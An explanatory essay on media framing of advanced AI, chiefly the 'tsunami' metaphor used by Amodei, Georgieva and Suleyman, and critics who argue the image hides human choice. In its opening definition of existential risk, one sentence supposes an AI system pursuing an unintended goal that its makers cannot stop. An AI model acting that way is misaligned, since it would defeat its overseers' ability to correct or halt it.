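# How the media frame advanced AI: the approaching wave, the dismissed warning, and what each does to public opinion

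## News frames, metaphors and how their effects are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which once required a human mind, such as translating a contract, writing a program or reading a medical scan. In news coverage, "advanced AI" usually means the most capable systems companies now offer and the more capable ones they are trying to build, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do the full range of human intellectual work. Journalists and popular writers often describe this technology as a wave or tsunami about to strike, and the people who worry about it as doomers, salesmen or believers. Media researchers call such ways of presenting an issue frames. They count how often the press uses them and run experiments to test whether they change what the public fears and which policies it supports.

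People's fears about AI include immediate harms and existential risk. Immediate harms are those that AI already causes or is about to cause, such as biased hiring decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, for instance because a system more capable than its makers pursues a goal they never intended and they cannot stop it. A reporter can interview someone who has suffered an immediate harm. The case for existential risk rests on arguments about future systems, laboratory tests of present ones and expert opinion, so readers' views of it depend heavily on whether they trust the people making it.

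For years, existential risk from AI was mostly a topic for philosophers, novelists and a small research community. It became front-page news at the end of May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk, a 22-word sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems. A reporter could present the statement as experts raising an alarm or as executives advertising the power of their own products without getting any facts wrong.

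### Frames and agendas

In *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them stand out in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. Most later work cites this definition. A text can frame a situation without doing all four. Entman's example is American coverage of foreign affairs during the Cold War, which treated civil wars abroad as problems, identified communist rebels as their source, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and commended American support for the other side.

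Suppose a company releases a program that does most of a junior accountant's work, and its chief executive predicts that many such jobs will disappear. Here are three invented headlines for the story.

| Headline | Problem | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI wave will hit accountants within a year" | Workers are not ready | The advance of the technology | Retrain before it arrives |
| "AI boss predicts doom for accountants, sells more software" | A sales pitch passes for news | A company's self-interest | Discount the prediction |
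| "No rules in place as firms swap accountants for AI" | Nobody answers for the layoffs | Employers' decisions and a gap in the law | Regulate |

The moral judgments also differ. In the wave version nobody has done wrong, in the sales version the chief executive is cynical, and in the version about rules employers and legislators are negligent. All these differences come from selection, since the three headlines fit the same facts.

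The same frame can be used to argue for or against a technology. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) give the example of a frame stressing public accountability, which can support paying for AI research in the name of national security or banning the government from using facial recognition. The two frames at the center of their study do each lean one way. "Social progress" presents AI as a solution to problems, and "Pandora's box" presents it as a danger out of control. The dangers in the Pandora's box frame include job losses, invasion of privacy and threats to human existence, so a reader's reaction to such a story doesn't show which of these alarmed her. This makes it hard to tell whether talk of extinction has an effect that talk of unemployment does not.

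In 2007 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman described a framing effect as a change of opinion that follows from a change in how someone presents an issue. The most famous demonstration, which Entman retells, comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose a program against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the options were to save 200 people for certain or to take a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72 percent took the certain option. When the same certain option was described as 400 people dying, 22 percent took it. The two descriptions are equivalent, so a consistent person would have chosen the same option either way.

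News about AI rarely frames an issue by only rewording the same facts. More often it stresses one consideration rather than another, and a change in opinion caused by that choice is called an emphasis framing effect. Entman cites American surveys about AIDS, in which a majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. These answers don't show faulty reasoning, because the two questions raised different considerations. Similarly, someone who reads about job losses and then supports retraining may have learned of a good reason for it, so an emphasis framing effect is not in itself evidence that the press has misled anyone. Finding a frame in an article also doesn't establish that it changed readers' opinions. Entman notes that a committed civil libertarian might reject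 mandatory testing however the question was worded.

Agenda setting, a different kind of influence, affects salience, meaning how high people rank an issue among all the problems they care about, whatever they think should be done about it. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 American presidential campaign. None had firmly decided how to vote, and each was asked to name the main issues facing the government. McCombs and Shaw then measured how much attention the newspapers, magazines and broadcasts serving the town gave each issue. The correlation between this coverage and the voters' answers was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. This fits the remark they quote from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, that the press may often fail to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful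 in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw cautioned that their correlation did not prove agenda setting. They had compared the town as a whole with its media as a whole, and the two could also match if editors follow their readers' concerns, or if both respond to the same events. A month of tsunami headlines about AI could therefore push it up the list of public worries without changing anyone's mind about regulation, or could change minds about regulation while AI stayed where it was on the list.

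### What a metaphor carries with it

The wave frame is built on a metaphor. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that metaphors are part of how people think, not only ornaments of speech. Their paper *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System* (1980) describes a metaphor as mapping part of the structure of one concept onto another. People understand arguments partly in terms of war, so they speak of winning an argument, losing ground or shooting down an opponent. The mapping also carries implications, so if time is money, it is also a limited resource that people can waste, budget or run out of.

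Researchers call the familiar concept in a metaphor the source and the concept it helps explain the target. When AI is described as a wave, the water corresponds to the technology, the people on the shore to workers or the public, the height of the wave to the scale of the change, and landfall to the date the change arrives. The metaphor also suggests sensible responses, such as sounding an alarm, building walls, moving to high ground or, if the wave is small enough, learning to surf. The "refugee flood" of European politics works in the same way. According to *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, a flood calls for dams, so fences start to look like the natural response to refugees.

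In a preliminary survey for *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky asked 28 people to imagine either a literal virus infecting a city or a literal wild beast preying on it. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to trace its source and prevent its spread, with measures such as a vaccine or public education. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky then needed an experiment to test whether people reason the same way when the virus or the beast stands for crime.

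The mapping is always partial. Lakoff and Johnson write that each metaphor "hides more than it highlights", which is why people use many inconsistent metaphors for any abstract idea. Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* collects 55 analogies for AI, among them a brain, an alien, a weapon, the new electricity and a trick, and traces how some of them affect policy. Calling AI a product, for example, makes product-safety law seem the obvious tool, although that law may miss dangers that arise while a company is still developing a system. The summary list of 55 has no entry for a wave or a flood, but the idea of AI as a natural force recurs across studies of the media, according to Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* (2025), a survey of recent research.

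### Counting articles and testing readers

Content analysis is the systematic coding of a sample of articles to measure what the coverage contains. Researchers choose the outlets and dates, write rules for each category, and have people or software apply the rules to every item. The rules can be mechanical. McCombs and Shaw, for example, counted a television story as "major" if it ran for at least 45 seconds or was one of the three lead stories. Two coders should code the same article the same way, and researchers report how closely they agree, because a category measures very little if coders cannot agree on it.

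Content analysis measures what the press printed or broadcast. Brewer and colleagues report social progress frames in 55 percent of AI coverage from March to October 2020 and Pandora's box frames in 33 percent. Such figures depend on the choice of outlets and search terms. A passing phrase also counts as much as a front-page headline unless the coding rules separate them, and Entman complained that coders too often add up positive and negative remarks without considering which ones an ordinary reader would notice. Even flawless coding would not show how the coverage affected people.

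An ordinary survey does not show whether news coverage changes opinion either. If people who read a lot of technology news are keener on AI, the news may have made them so, or they may read it because they were already enthusiastic. Brewer and colleagues surveyed the same people twice to track change over time, which helps, but a third factor could still cause both the reading and the change in opinion.

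A survey experiment deals with the problem by randomly assigning participants to read different texts and then asking everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and other traits, including those no researcher thought to measure. A difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must then come from the text. Researchers can more easily tell which part of the text caused it if the texts differ in only one respect. In one experiment, Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave everyone the same report on crime, except that a single word was "beast" for some readers and "virus" for others. If one group had instead read a vivid article about a tsunami of job losses and the other a dry one about software, any difference in their answers could come from the metaphor, the job losses or the vividness.

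Experiments of this kind make up a small part of the research on public attitudes to AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies published since 2011. Nearly 60 percent relied on surveys, 12.4 percent (about 31 studies) used survey experiments, and 3.2 percent (about eight) analyzed news media. AGI was almost absent from the empirical work.

### Reading the numbers

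In a hypothetical experiment, a thousand people read a neutral article about AI, and another thousand read the same article with "wave" in the headline and opening sentence. Everyone then rates their concern from 1 to 5. The neutral group averages 3.0 and the wave group 3.2. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average, is 1 in both groups.

The difference is 0.2. Its standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is the square root of 1/1,000 + 1/1,000, or about 0.045. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.29. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95 percent of the intervals they computed this way would contain the true difference. The interval is well above zero, so the effect is reliable.

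A shift of 0.2 is also small. It would result if one reader in five moved up one point and the other four did not move. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the wave group would be more concerned than a randomly chosen member of the neutral group about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the headline had no effect. "Statistically significant" means only that chance is a poor explanation for a difference, and with enough participants even a trivial difference will be significant. With 100 people in each group instead of 1,000, the same difference of 0.2 would have an interval from about −0.08 to 0.48. A newspaper might then mistakenly report that the metaphor "had no effect", when the study was too small to tell.

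Researchers are also more likely to find a false effect when they ask many questions. By convention, they accept a 5 percent risk of declaring an effect where none exists. If they compare the two groups on 20 independent questions, with no real effect on any of them, they have a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). The Bonferroni correction, the simplest adjustment for multiple tests, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. Each of the 20 must then pass at 0.25 percent, which brings the overall risk back to about 5 percent. Researchers can also preregister a study, which means filing a dated plan with their hypotheses, sample size and main analysis before they collect any data. Readers can then check whether the headline result is the one the researchers planned to test or one they found afterwards among many.

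Survey experiments are still not much like ordinary life. Participants are usually paid to read one short text once and answer straight away. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's online experiments took five to six minutes. Such experiments cannot show whether an effect lasts until the following week, or what a hundred similar headlines do over a year. They also measure stated opinions, and ticking "strongly support" beside a law on AI takes far less effort than writing to a legislator. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) pooled 138 experiments on political topics and found that framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behavior.

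They also found that effects were small in the more realistic studies, where people met competing frames. People who follow the news about AI normally meet competing frames too, having read both that a tsunami is coming and that talk of a tsunami is marketing. The neutral group in an experiment run today has also seen those headlines, which may shrink the measured difference even if the headlines once had a large effect. Existing loyalties can matter as well. In *Reality Bites*, a survey experiment run during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration, Bechtel and colleagues (2015) found that voters responded to frames by falling back on their party attachments, whichever way the frame pointed.

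## The warning that AI is an approaching wave

On February 24, 2026, the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath released a podcast interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Kamath had read Amodei's two long essays on AI, one hopeful and one grim, and asked whether something had happened between them to change his mind. Amodei replied that his views were about the same as always. Research on understanding and controlling AI systems had gone a little better than he expected, and society's response had gone a little worse. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026), he said that AI models were close to human intelligence and that few people seemed to recognize it: "It's as if this tsunami is coming at us." He added that it was close enough to see on the horizon, but people explained it away as "just a trick of the light".

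This image shows both a wave and the people on the beach, and Amodei used it to complain about how people were responding to AI. He said the public had not grasped the risks, so governments had not acted on them, and some people even wanted to speed the technology up.

Amodei bases his tsunami warning on what AI researchers call scaling laws, the patterns by which a model's performance improves predictably as its makers add data, computing power and size. He saw the first signs of them in 2019, when he worked at OpenAI, but many people there and elsewhere did not believe them. He told Kamath that over ten years he has repeatedly seen someone extend a simple curve, reach a conclusion almost nobody accepts, and turn out to be right. People reject the conclusion because it would be too strange or because nobody else seems to believe it, but neither is a reason to think the trend will change.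 The tsunami image also implies that ignoring a real danger is a worse mistake than fleeing a false one.

The image of a wave makes doubters seem unwilling to look, which the argument doesn't justify. Someone might doubt Amodei's forecast because she expects progress to level off, or because she thinks companies will be slow to adopt new AI. These are claims about evidence, and she could be right. Amodei was more careful in an essay published that January. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he wrote that AI will surpass humans at essentially everything within a few years if exponential progress continues, "which is not certain".

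### A warning from a company that builds AI

Two journalists responded to Amodei's warning by pointing out that his own company is helping to make the wave. Angelo (2026), writing for Fortune in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, called Anthropic part of the "seismic shift" behind it and noted that the company had launched new tools for human resources and investment banking that same day. Landymore, writing for the technology site Futurism in *Anthropic CEO Warns of “Tsunami” on Horizon*, said more bluntly that Anthropic would have "a major hand" in any tsunami, citing the crash in software shares that followed the release of its Claude Cowork agent. He also complained that such predictions encourage fatalism.

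Kamath put versions of this suspicion to Amodei. He asked whether a company in Amodei's position has to project humility, and whether regulation would keep newcomers out of the market. Later he asked whether the whole performance wasn't "a bit like rich people saying capitalism is bad" while they keep getting richer.

Amodei answered that warning about risks "is not in our commercial interest", and that telling customers your product could be dangerous is a poor way to sell it. He asked people to judge Anthropic by what it does. In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Anthropic held back an early version of its Claude model for fear of starting an arms race. He thinks it gave up the lead among consumers by doing so. Anthropic also backed SB 53, a California law that makes AI companies disclose their safety tests. The law exempts any company with revenue under $500 million, so by his count it applies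 to Anthropic and three or four others. He conceded that some people in the industry may warn about risks without meaning it.

The exemption is a good answer to the charge about newcomers, since a rule that spares small companies can hardly be designed to crush them. The claim about marketing is weaker, because Amodei offered no evidence of how such warnings affect sales, and a warning that makes a product sound dangerous also makes it sound powerful. He also invited people to look at the company's actions, but these don't all support him. He told Kamath that Anthropic tries to make few promises and to keep those it makes. Landymore reported that in the same week the company dropped a central pledge not to train or release a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards.

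None of this settles whether a tsunami is coming, since someone who profits from a warning can still be right. Amodei used the tsunami to describe what the public fails to see, but he changed metaphors when Kamath made the comparison with rich critics of capitalism. To describe his own job, he called AI a car that "we" are steering toward a good place, around trees and potholes, and that might occasionally have to slow down. The change is telling because a car, unlike a tsunami, has a driver and a brake.

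### Georgieva's tsunami and the headlines

Kristalina Georgieva, who has no AI to sell, used the word nearly two years before Amodei's interview. She is managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and lends to governments in difficulty. In Zurich in May 2024, she said AI was hitting the labor market "like a tsunami". Reuters reported in *Artificial intelligence hitting labour forces like a “tsunami”* that she said AI would probably affect 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 percent worldwide within two years. *AI will hit the labor market like a ‘tsunami,’ IMF chief warns* (Confino, 2024) reported that she also said at the event that AI could bring a tremendous increase in productivity "if we manage it well".

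Georgieva repeated the image on January 23, 2026, on a panel at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. Enoch quoted her remarks in *Kristalina Georgieva*, a report for the broadcaster Arise. She expected AI to affect 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies in the coming years, "either enhanced or eliminated or transformed", and 40 percent globally. "This is like a tsunami hitting the labor market," she said. She added that one job in ten in advanced economies is already enhanced and pays better, that the people who hold these jobs spend more in local restaurants and shops, and that total employment seems to rise slightly as a result. But she also said that AI removes the tasks that usually make up entry-level jobs, so young people struggle to find a good first position, and that workers whose jobs AI does not touch are falling behind on pay. Her biggest worry was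 that nobody has worked out how to make the technology safe or inclusive.

Fortune, reporting on the panel, explained that roughly half of the workers in the exposed 60 percent could benefit from AI. For the others, AI is likely to automate key tasks, which could lower pay and slow hiring. On that reading, about 30 percent of jobs in advanced economies are at risk of harm from AI, and not all of those will disappear.

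The headline on Enoch's story had AI "Threatening 60% Of Jobs In Advanced Economies". Gulf News' *AI tsunami could disrupt 40% of jobs worldwide, IMF chief warns* was closer, and its text listed enhancement alongside transformation and displacement. Business Today's *AI ‘tsunami’ will leave young workers & middle class at risk* (2026) had the worst of her news in its headline and the one job in ten directly below. In the body of *AI productivity gains are making the rich richer*, Bove (2026) left out the word "enhanced" and wrote that AI could "transform or eliminate" 60 percent of jobs, although he then explained at length how higher pay at the top might help low-wage workers. eNCA reported the same two percentages under a cheerful headline, *IMF chief says AI holds risks, 'tremendous opportunity' for global economy*, in a story on an interview she gave before leaving for Davos. These few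 stories can't establish how the press as a whole behaves, but readers who stopped at their headlines usually got a darker message than those who read on.

Georgieva deserves some of the blame. She applied the word "tsunami", which suggests only destruction, to the whole 60 percent, including the jobs that would be improved. An editor with room for ten words was likely to keep "tsunami" and the number.

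Her reassuring evidence is also less about AI than it sounds. The one job in ten seems to come from research she had summarized nine days earlier. *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work* (Georgieva, 2026) reported that one job posting in ten in advanced economies requires at least one new skill. More than half of that demand is for information technology, but it also covers skills such as telecare in hospitals and social media in marketing. The gain in total employment is also tied to new skills in general, with employment in American regions rising by 1.3 percent for each percentage point added to the share of postings that required them. The result specific to AI was negative. Where employers were keenest to hire people with AI skills, the occupations most vulnerable to AI had 3.6 percent fewer workers five years on than they did in places with less of that demand. During the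 same Davos meeting, she told a World Economic Forum podcast that the fear of AI shrinking employment "so far is not proven by data". She was right about total employment, but the figure she had just cited could not show the effect of AI in particular.

The date is the part of the warning that has held up worst. The percentages come from an IMF report of January 2024. If Reuters quoted her correctly in May 2024, the two years ended in May 2026, but in January 2026 she gave the same percentages for "the next years". "Affected" is also so vague that it would be hard to say when 60 percent of jobs had been affected.

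### Suleyman's waves

Amodei and Georgieva used the image in passing, but Mustafa Suleyman built a theory on it. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI. *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Bhaskar, begins with flood myths, from the Hindu story of Manu to Noah's ark, and with real walls of water, "unstoppable, uncontrollable, uncontainable". The book then defines a "wave" as the worldwide spread of a generation of technology built around one general-purpose invention, meaning one with uses across the whole economy.

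The wave spreads because a useful technology gets cheaper and easier to use, so more people acquire it and use it in ways its inventors never imagined. In a passage from the book, reprinted in *FROM THE PAGE* (Rowe, 2025), Suleyman writes that the inventors of the atomic bomb could no more prevent a nuclear war decades later than Henry Ford could prevent car crashes. The next wave combines AI with synthetic biology, the design of new organisms. Suleyman describes a seminar shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic at which a professor showed how fast the price of DNA synthesizers, machines that print strands of DNA, was falling. They already cost only tens of thousands of dollars and fitted on a bench in a garage. The professor concluded that a single person probably had the capacity to kill a billion people. Falling prices could spread that capacity even though no government would choose to.

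The audience squirmed, raised objections and went to dinner. Suleyman went with them, and later named the reaction "pessimism aversion", the habit of looking away from conclusions that are too dark. The term turns Amodei's "trick of the light" into a psychological diagnosis, and it has the same weakness, because it can also be used to dismiss reasonable objections. Some years earlier, Suleyman had warned technology executives that AI would put large numbers of people out of work. They asked why the economic indicators showed no sign of this, and argued that new demand would create new jobs. He presents their response as another case of looking away, but it was reasonable to ask about the indicators. To his credit, he also writes that he would like nothing more than to be proved wrong.

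Suleyman wants "containment", the ability to monitor, curtail, control and perhaps even close down a technology. He thinks letting the wave run invites catastrophe and trying to stop all progress invites stagnation, while a state determined to prevent every misuse would have to watch everyone all the time. Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an extract from the book, argues that regulation is essential but not enough, because it doesn't stop accidents or determined criminals and because countries that want to control the technology also want to own it. He proposes questions for judging how containable a technology is. One is whether an alternative is ready, since governments could ban CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, partly because cheaper and safer substitutes existed. Others are whether the technology runs without human supervision and whether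 making it depends on something scarce, as AI depends on advanced chips. The book's ten steps begin with technical safety work by the relatively few people who build these systems and widen to include the rest of society.

A review in Issues in Science and Technology called the book "ultimately unsatisfying" and its policy proposals the most problematic part. The reviewers traced its argument through its chapter titles. The first is "Containment Is Not Possible" and the second-to-last is "Containment Must Be Possible", where "must" expresses a need but doesn't show that containment can be done.

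### Earlier waves and floods

Suleyman's waves have a well-known precedent in *The Third Wave* (1980), in which the American futurist Alvin Toffler divided history into an agricultural wave that took thousands of years, an industrial one that took about three hundred, and a third, built on computers and information, that he expected to take a few decades. Toffler's waves are historical periods rather than dangers to flee. They overlap and collide, and people living through one may not know it.

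The roboticist Hans Moravec used a different water metaphor in a 1998 essay on when computers would match the human brain. He pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and memorization in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. He compared improving computers to a flood slowly rising over this landscape. He wrote that the water had covered the lowlands half a century earlier and had now reached the foothills, and he suggested building arks.

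In Moravec's image of a rising flood, AI overtakes human abilities gradually and in a definite order, starting with those on the lowest ground. The tsunami image implies a sudden impact but no order in which abilities will be overtaken. Both images are in use, and they suit different beliefs about how AI will arrive.

### The metaphor, feature by feature

The word "tsunami" may suggest half a dozen ideas at once to a listener, and the people who use it do not believe all of them.

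| Feature | Amodei | Georgieva | Suleyman |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is fast | Yes, a few years at most | Yes, faster than policy | Yes, and accelerating |
| It is vast | Yes, essentially all human work | Yes, but partly beneficial | Yes, intelligence and life itself |
| It arrives at one moment | Suggested, then qualified | No, it is already here | No, it spreads as prices fall |
| People can see it coming | Yes, this is his main point | In part | The wave yes, its effects no |
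| It starts outside human control | No, though he calls it inevitable | No | Partly |
| The right response is to prepare | Partly, but mainly to steer | Largely | Partly, but mainly to contain |

All three use the wave to mean speed and scale. The image also implies a single moment of arrival, which they mostly don't intend. Amodei does speak of something "about to happen", but elsewhere in the interview he expects AI to take over coding first and the rest of software engineering later, and he advises people to take it "one step at a time". In his January essay he spread the disruption of half of all entry-level office jobs over one to five years. He also likes to describe progress as a curve, which has no single moment of arrival, as in his interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Kamath's episode is ambiguous about the timing, since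 its title is *The AI Tsunami is Here & Society Isn't Ready* but the tsunami is still on the horizon in the recording.

The tsunami metaphor fits worst on visibility. In deep water a real tsunami is usually too low for a ship's crew to notice, and the warning comes from instruments. By the time people on a beach can see it, they have minutes left. Suleyman and Bhaskar write of a tsunami "appearing without warning on the horizon", which is nearly the opposite of what Amodei uses the image to convey. Amodei's evidence is like an instrument reading, a trend in test results that he extends into the future. People who doubt him are questioning whether the trend can be trusted that far ahead, not denying something in plain view. To answer them, he would need evidence that the trend is a reliable guide.

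Critics object most to the idea that the wave begins outside human control. Georgieva rejects it outright. She wrote in January 2024 that it was "still within our power" to make AI bring prosperity for all, and in her 2026 article she makes the outcome depend on policy. Amodei wants laws and has imposed some restraints on his own company, though in his January essay he described the passage ahead as "turbulent and inevitable". Suleyman comes closest to accepting the idea. He writes that expansion is "the inherent nature of technology" and that progress has moved beyond anyone's direct control. But he attributes this to inventors and companies competing for money and nations competing for advantage. People can change those incentives, unlike the causes of an earthquake. The comparison with Ford is misleading for a similar reason. Ford could not stop car accidents, but governments have done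 a good deal about them with driving tests, speed limits and seat belts.

Much of Georgieva's program is meant to protect people from the effects of AI, as walls and high ground protect them from a tsunami. She wants governments to retrain workers, support those who lose their jobs, and provide affordable housing so that people can move to where the work is. Amodei and Suleyman want to act on the technology itself. Amodei favors a law that makes AI companies disclose their safety tests, and he is willing to slow down for a while. Suleyman's idea of containment includes shutting a technology down. Someone who heard only the word "tsunami" would have little reason to think of these measures, because nobody regulates a wave or shuts it down.

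## The objection that a wave hides human choice

Sarah O'Connor, who writes about work for the Financial Times, takes AI seriously but thinks the wave is the wrong metaphor for it. She spent several years reporting *We Are Not Machines*, a book about people whose jobs were already changing. She argues against the metaphor in the Irish Times' *Yes, AI could steal your job* (2026), a reprint of her Financial Times essay, and admits that she used to write in terms of waves and tsunamis herself.

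If a tsunami is coming, she argues, it makes sense to forecast where it will hit hardest and who should prepare, and afterwards to compensate the people whose livelihoods it swept away. But the image makes it seem foolish to think that people have any say over the wave's pace or direction. It also makes the heads of AI companies look like "earnest weathermen" who expect thanks for the warning. The Spectator's *Will robots simply bore us to extinction?* (2026), a review of her book, objected that these companies had "poured billions into building the wave machines".

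O'Connor replies that technological change is not a natural phenomenon, because laws, managers, customers and the balance of power in a workplace all affect what a technology does to people. She thinks the wave metaphor partly explains the many forecasts of how many jobs AI could affect, which range from only 92 million to 300 million to 40 percent of the world's jobs. Many forecasters ask a language model to compare its abilities with a list of the tasks in each job, and the answer varies with the model. Like Georgieva's percentages, a count of "exposed" jobs includes both jobs that may improve and jobs that may disappear.

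### What workers and employers chose

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI could do the work. There are more radiologists now than then. O'Connor explains that reading scans is only part of the job, that demand often grows when technology makes a service cheaper, and that insurers are nervous about fully autonomous systems because a faulty one can make mistakes much faster than an erring doctor. Of these reasons, only the insurers' caution is a decision about whether to use AI. The case is therefore good evidence against predicting employment from what a machine can do, but weaker evidence that anyone controls the outcome.

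Newsrooms are a clearer example. Some local journalists in Cleveland, Ohio, have heard from their employer that AI will now write their stories, while O'Connor's own employer has said that humans will go on writing its articles. Both could use the same technology, and she attributes the difference to their business models, their customers and the people who run them. O'Connor's employer may not be able to keep its policy, though, if a cheaper newsroom that uses AI takes its readers.

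Translators have had less say. In Allen's interview *The real risk of AI*, O'Connor described Petr, who translates subtitles from English into Czech and used to enjoy judging when two characters would switch from the formal to the informal word for "you". Agencies now run the subtitles through AI and ask people like him to correct the result at twice the speed for half the price. Some translators have moved into neighboring professions, and others have started selling directly to clients. O'Connor is right that they didn't stand paralyzed on the beach. But people who heed a tsunami warning also move to higher ground, and the translators' choices haven't changed what the agencies do.

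The miners she met in northern Sweden did change the technology. Their mine already had self-driving trucks, and management wanted a system to track everyone's location at all times, which the miners feared would mean surveillance. Under Swedish "co-determination", an employer must negotiate with workers before introducing technology that changes their jobs. The two sides agreed to ask the supplier for anonymous tags, so the company can now see where people are but can identify them only in an emergency.

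Hollywood's screenwriters won their terms on AI by striking. Their union was about to negotiate with the studios when ChatGPT came out in 2022, and the writers foresaw being paid less to polish scripts drafted by AI. The agreement lets writers decide whether to use AI and bars studios from using it to pay them less. O'Connor told Allen that many people don't think the strike was good for the industry, since a lot of production has left Los Angeles for cheaper places, although the strike was not the only cause.

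These cases are about how employers use AI. None of them slowed the arrival of more capable systems, which Amodei compared to a tsunami. For that, O'Connor turns to politics, citing protests against data centers, state laws and lawsuits over chatbots and child safety. She compares them with the early Factory Acts, which limited children's hours in British mills. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits makes a similar point about American school districts that have banned phones after people had treated them as a fact of life for years. Such comparisons are encouraging about harms that a society can notice and then correct, but less so about existential risk, where there might be no chance to correct anything.

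### What computers can do and what they should do

O'Connor takes her main distinction from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT who built Eliza, one of the first chatbots, in the mid-1960s. Eliza imitated a therapist, mostly by turning people's statements back on them. He was startled by how readily people treated it as human. He was more troubled that others immediately began imagining what such programs could do, without asking what they should do. In 1966 researchers at Stanford wrote that a similar program could one day give psychotherapy to several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum thought computers should not do this however good they became, because "respect, understanding and love are not technical problems".

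Weizenbaum had already made this argument in a journal article, *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972), before the 1976 book that O'Connor quotes. He wrote that people rightly sense that large data banks threaten them, but then let technologists frame the question. "Whoever dictates the questions in large part determines the answers," he wrote. A simple person would ask "Do we need these things?", but technologists ask how to make them safe.

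Even a perfect forecast of what AI will be able to do would leave people with decisions to make. If it were certain that AI could do everything Petr does by 2030, people would still have to decide whether agencies should be free to cut his pay, whether viewers should know that a machine wrote the subtitles, and whether anyone should build the system at all. Presenting the forecast as an approaching wave makes these questions easy to skip.

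However, saying what people should do is useful only if someone can do it, and technologists often answer that if they don't build a thing, someone else will. According to *Fair Warning*, an essay in Real Life by the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, Weizenbaum called this reasoning absurd in a 1985 interview and likened it to excusing a crime because others will commit it anyway. He was right that the excuse doesn't clear anyone's conscience. But it also contains a prediction that one person's refusal won't change the result, and his comparison doesn't show that this prediction is false.

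### Inevitability in the Senate and in executives' essays

Scholars call the view behind that prediction technological determinism. In its strong form, it holds that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) credits this view with drawing attention to hard limits, such as the energy AI systems need, but faults it for neglecting the institutions and organized groups that affect what gets built and used.

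Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this kind of thinking in six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She coded 15 hours of testimony and identified "AI is inevitable" as one of three ideas that industry witnesses kept repeating and senators took up. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA said the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker also said it could not be put back. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, said of the pause in AI development that some experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led him to rule out slowing AI down.

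He explained it a little differently, comparing AI to a gold rush with few law enforcers around. That is a human competition, and it continues partly because nobody polices it. He may have been making a realistic guess about politics. Even so, a chairman who predicts that a pause won't happen makes a pause less likely, because he is among the people who would have to arrange it.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines two hopeful essays from 2024, one by Amodei and one by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman wrote of a "path to the Intelligence Age", as though the destination were already set. He also summed up decades of competing research programs and enormous investments in three words, "deep learning worked". Amodei wrote that humanity was already heading toward democracy and the rule of law, at least as a tendency, and that AI offered a way to get there sooner.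 Barkett argues that both essays present the decisions of particular companies as a stage of history, and that neither considers a slower or differently governed development of AI, even to reject it. This reading is a little hard on Amodei, who hedged his claim, but it does show that hopeful writing about AI can make it seem inevitable just as easily as warnings can.

Talk of an approaching wave may also help bring about what it predicts. Fisher (2025) points out in *Making AI Inevitable* that the belief that AI will transform society creates pressure to develop it first. A government that thinks the winner will dominate the century has a reason to race, and its racing gives its rivals a reason to race too.

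### The reply: one country can't hold back the tide

People who call AI a wave can fairly say they are not telling anyone to give up, since Georgieva, Amodei and Suleyman all call for action. They can add that a tsunami warning saves lives even though nobody can stop the water, because people who hear it in time go uphill. If AI will soon put many people out of work, a metaphor that gets governments to prepare is worth having, whatever it leaves out.

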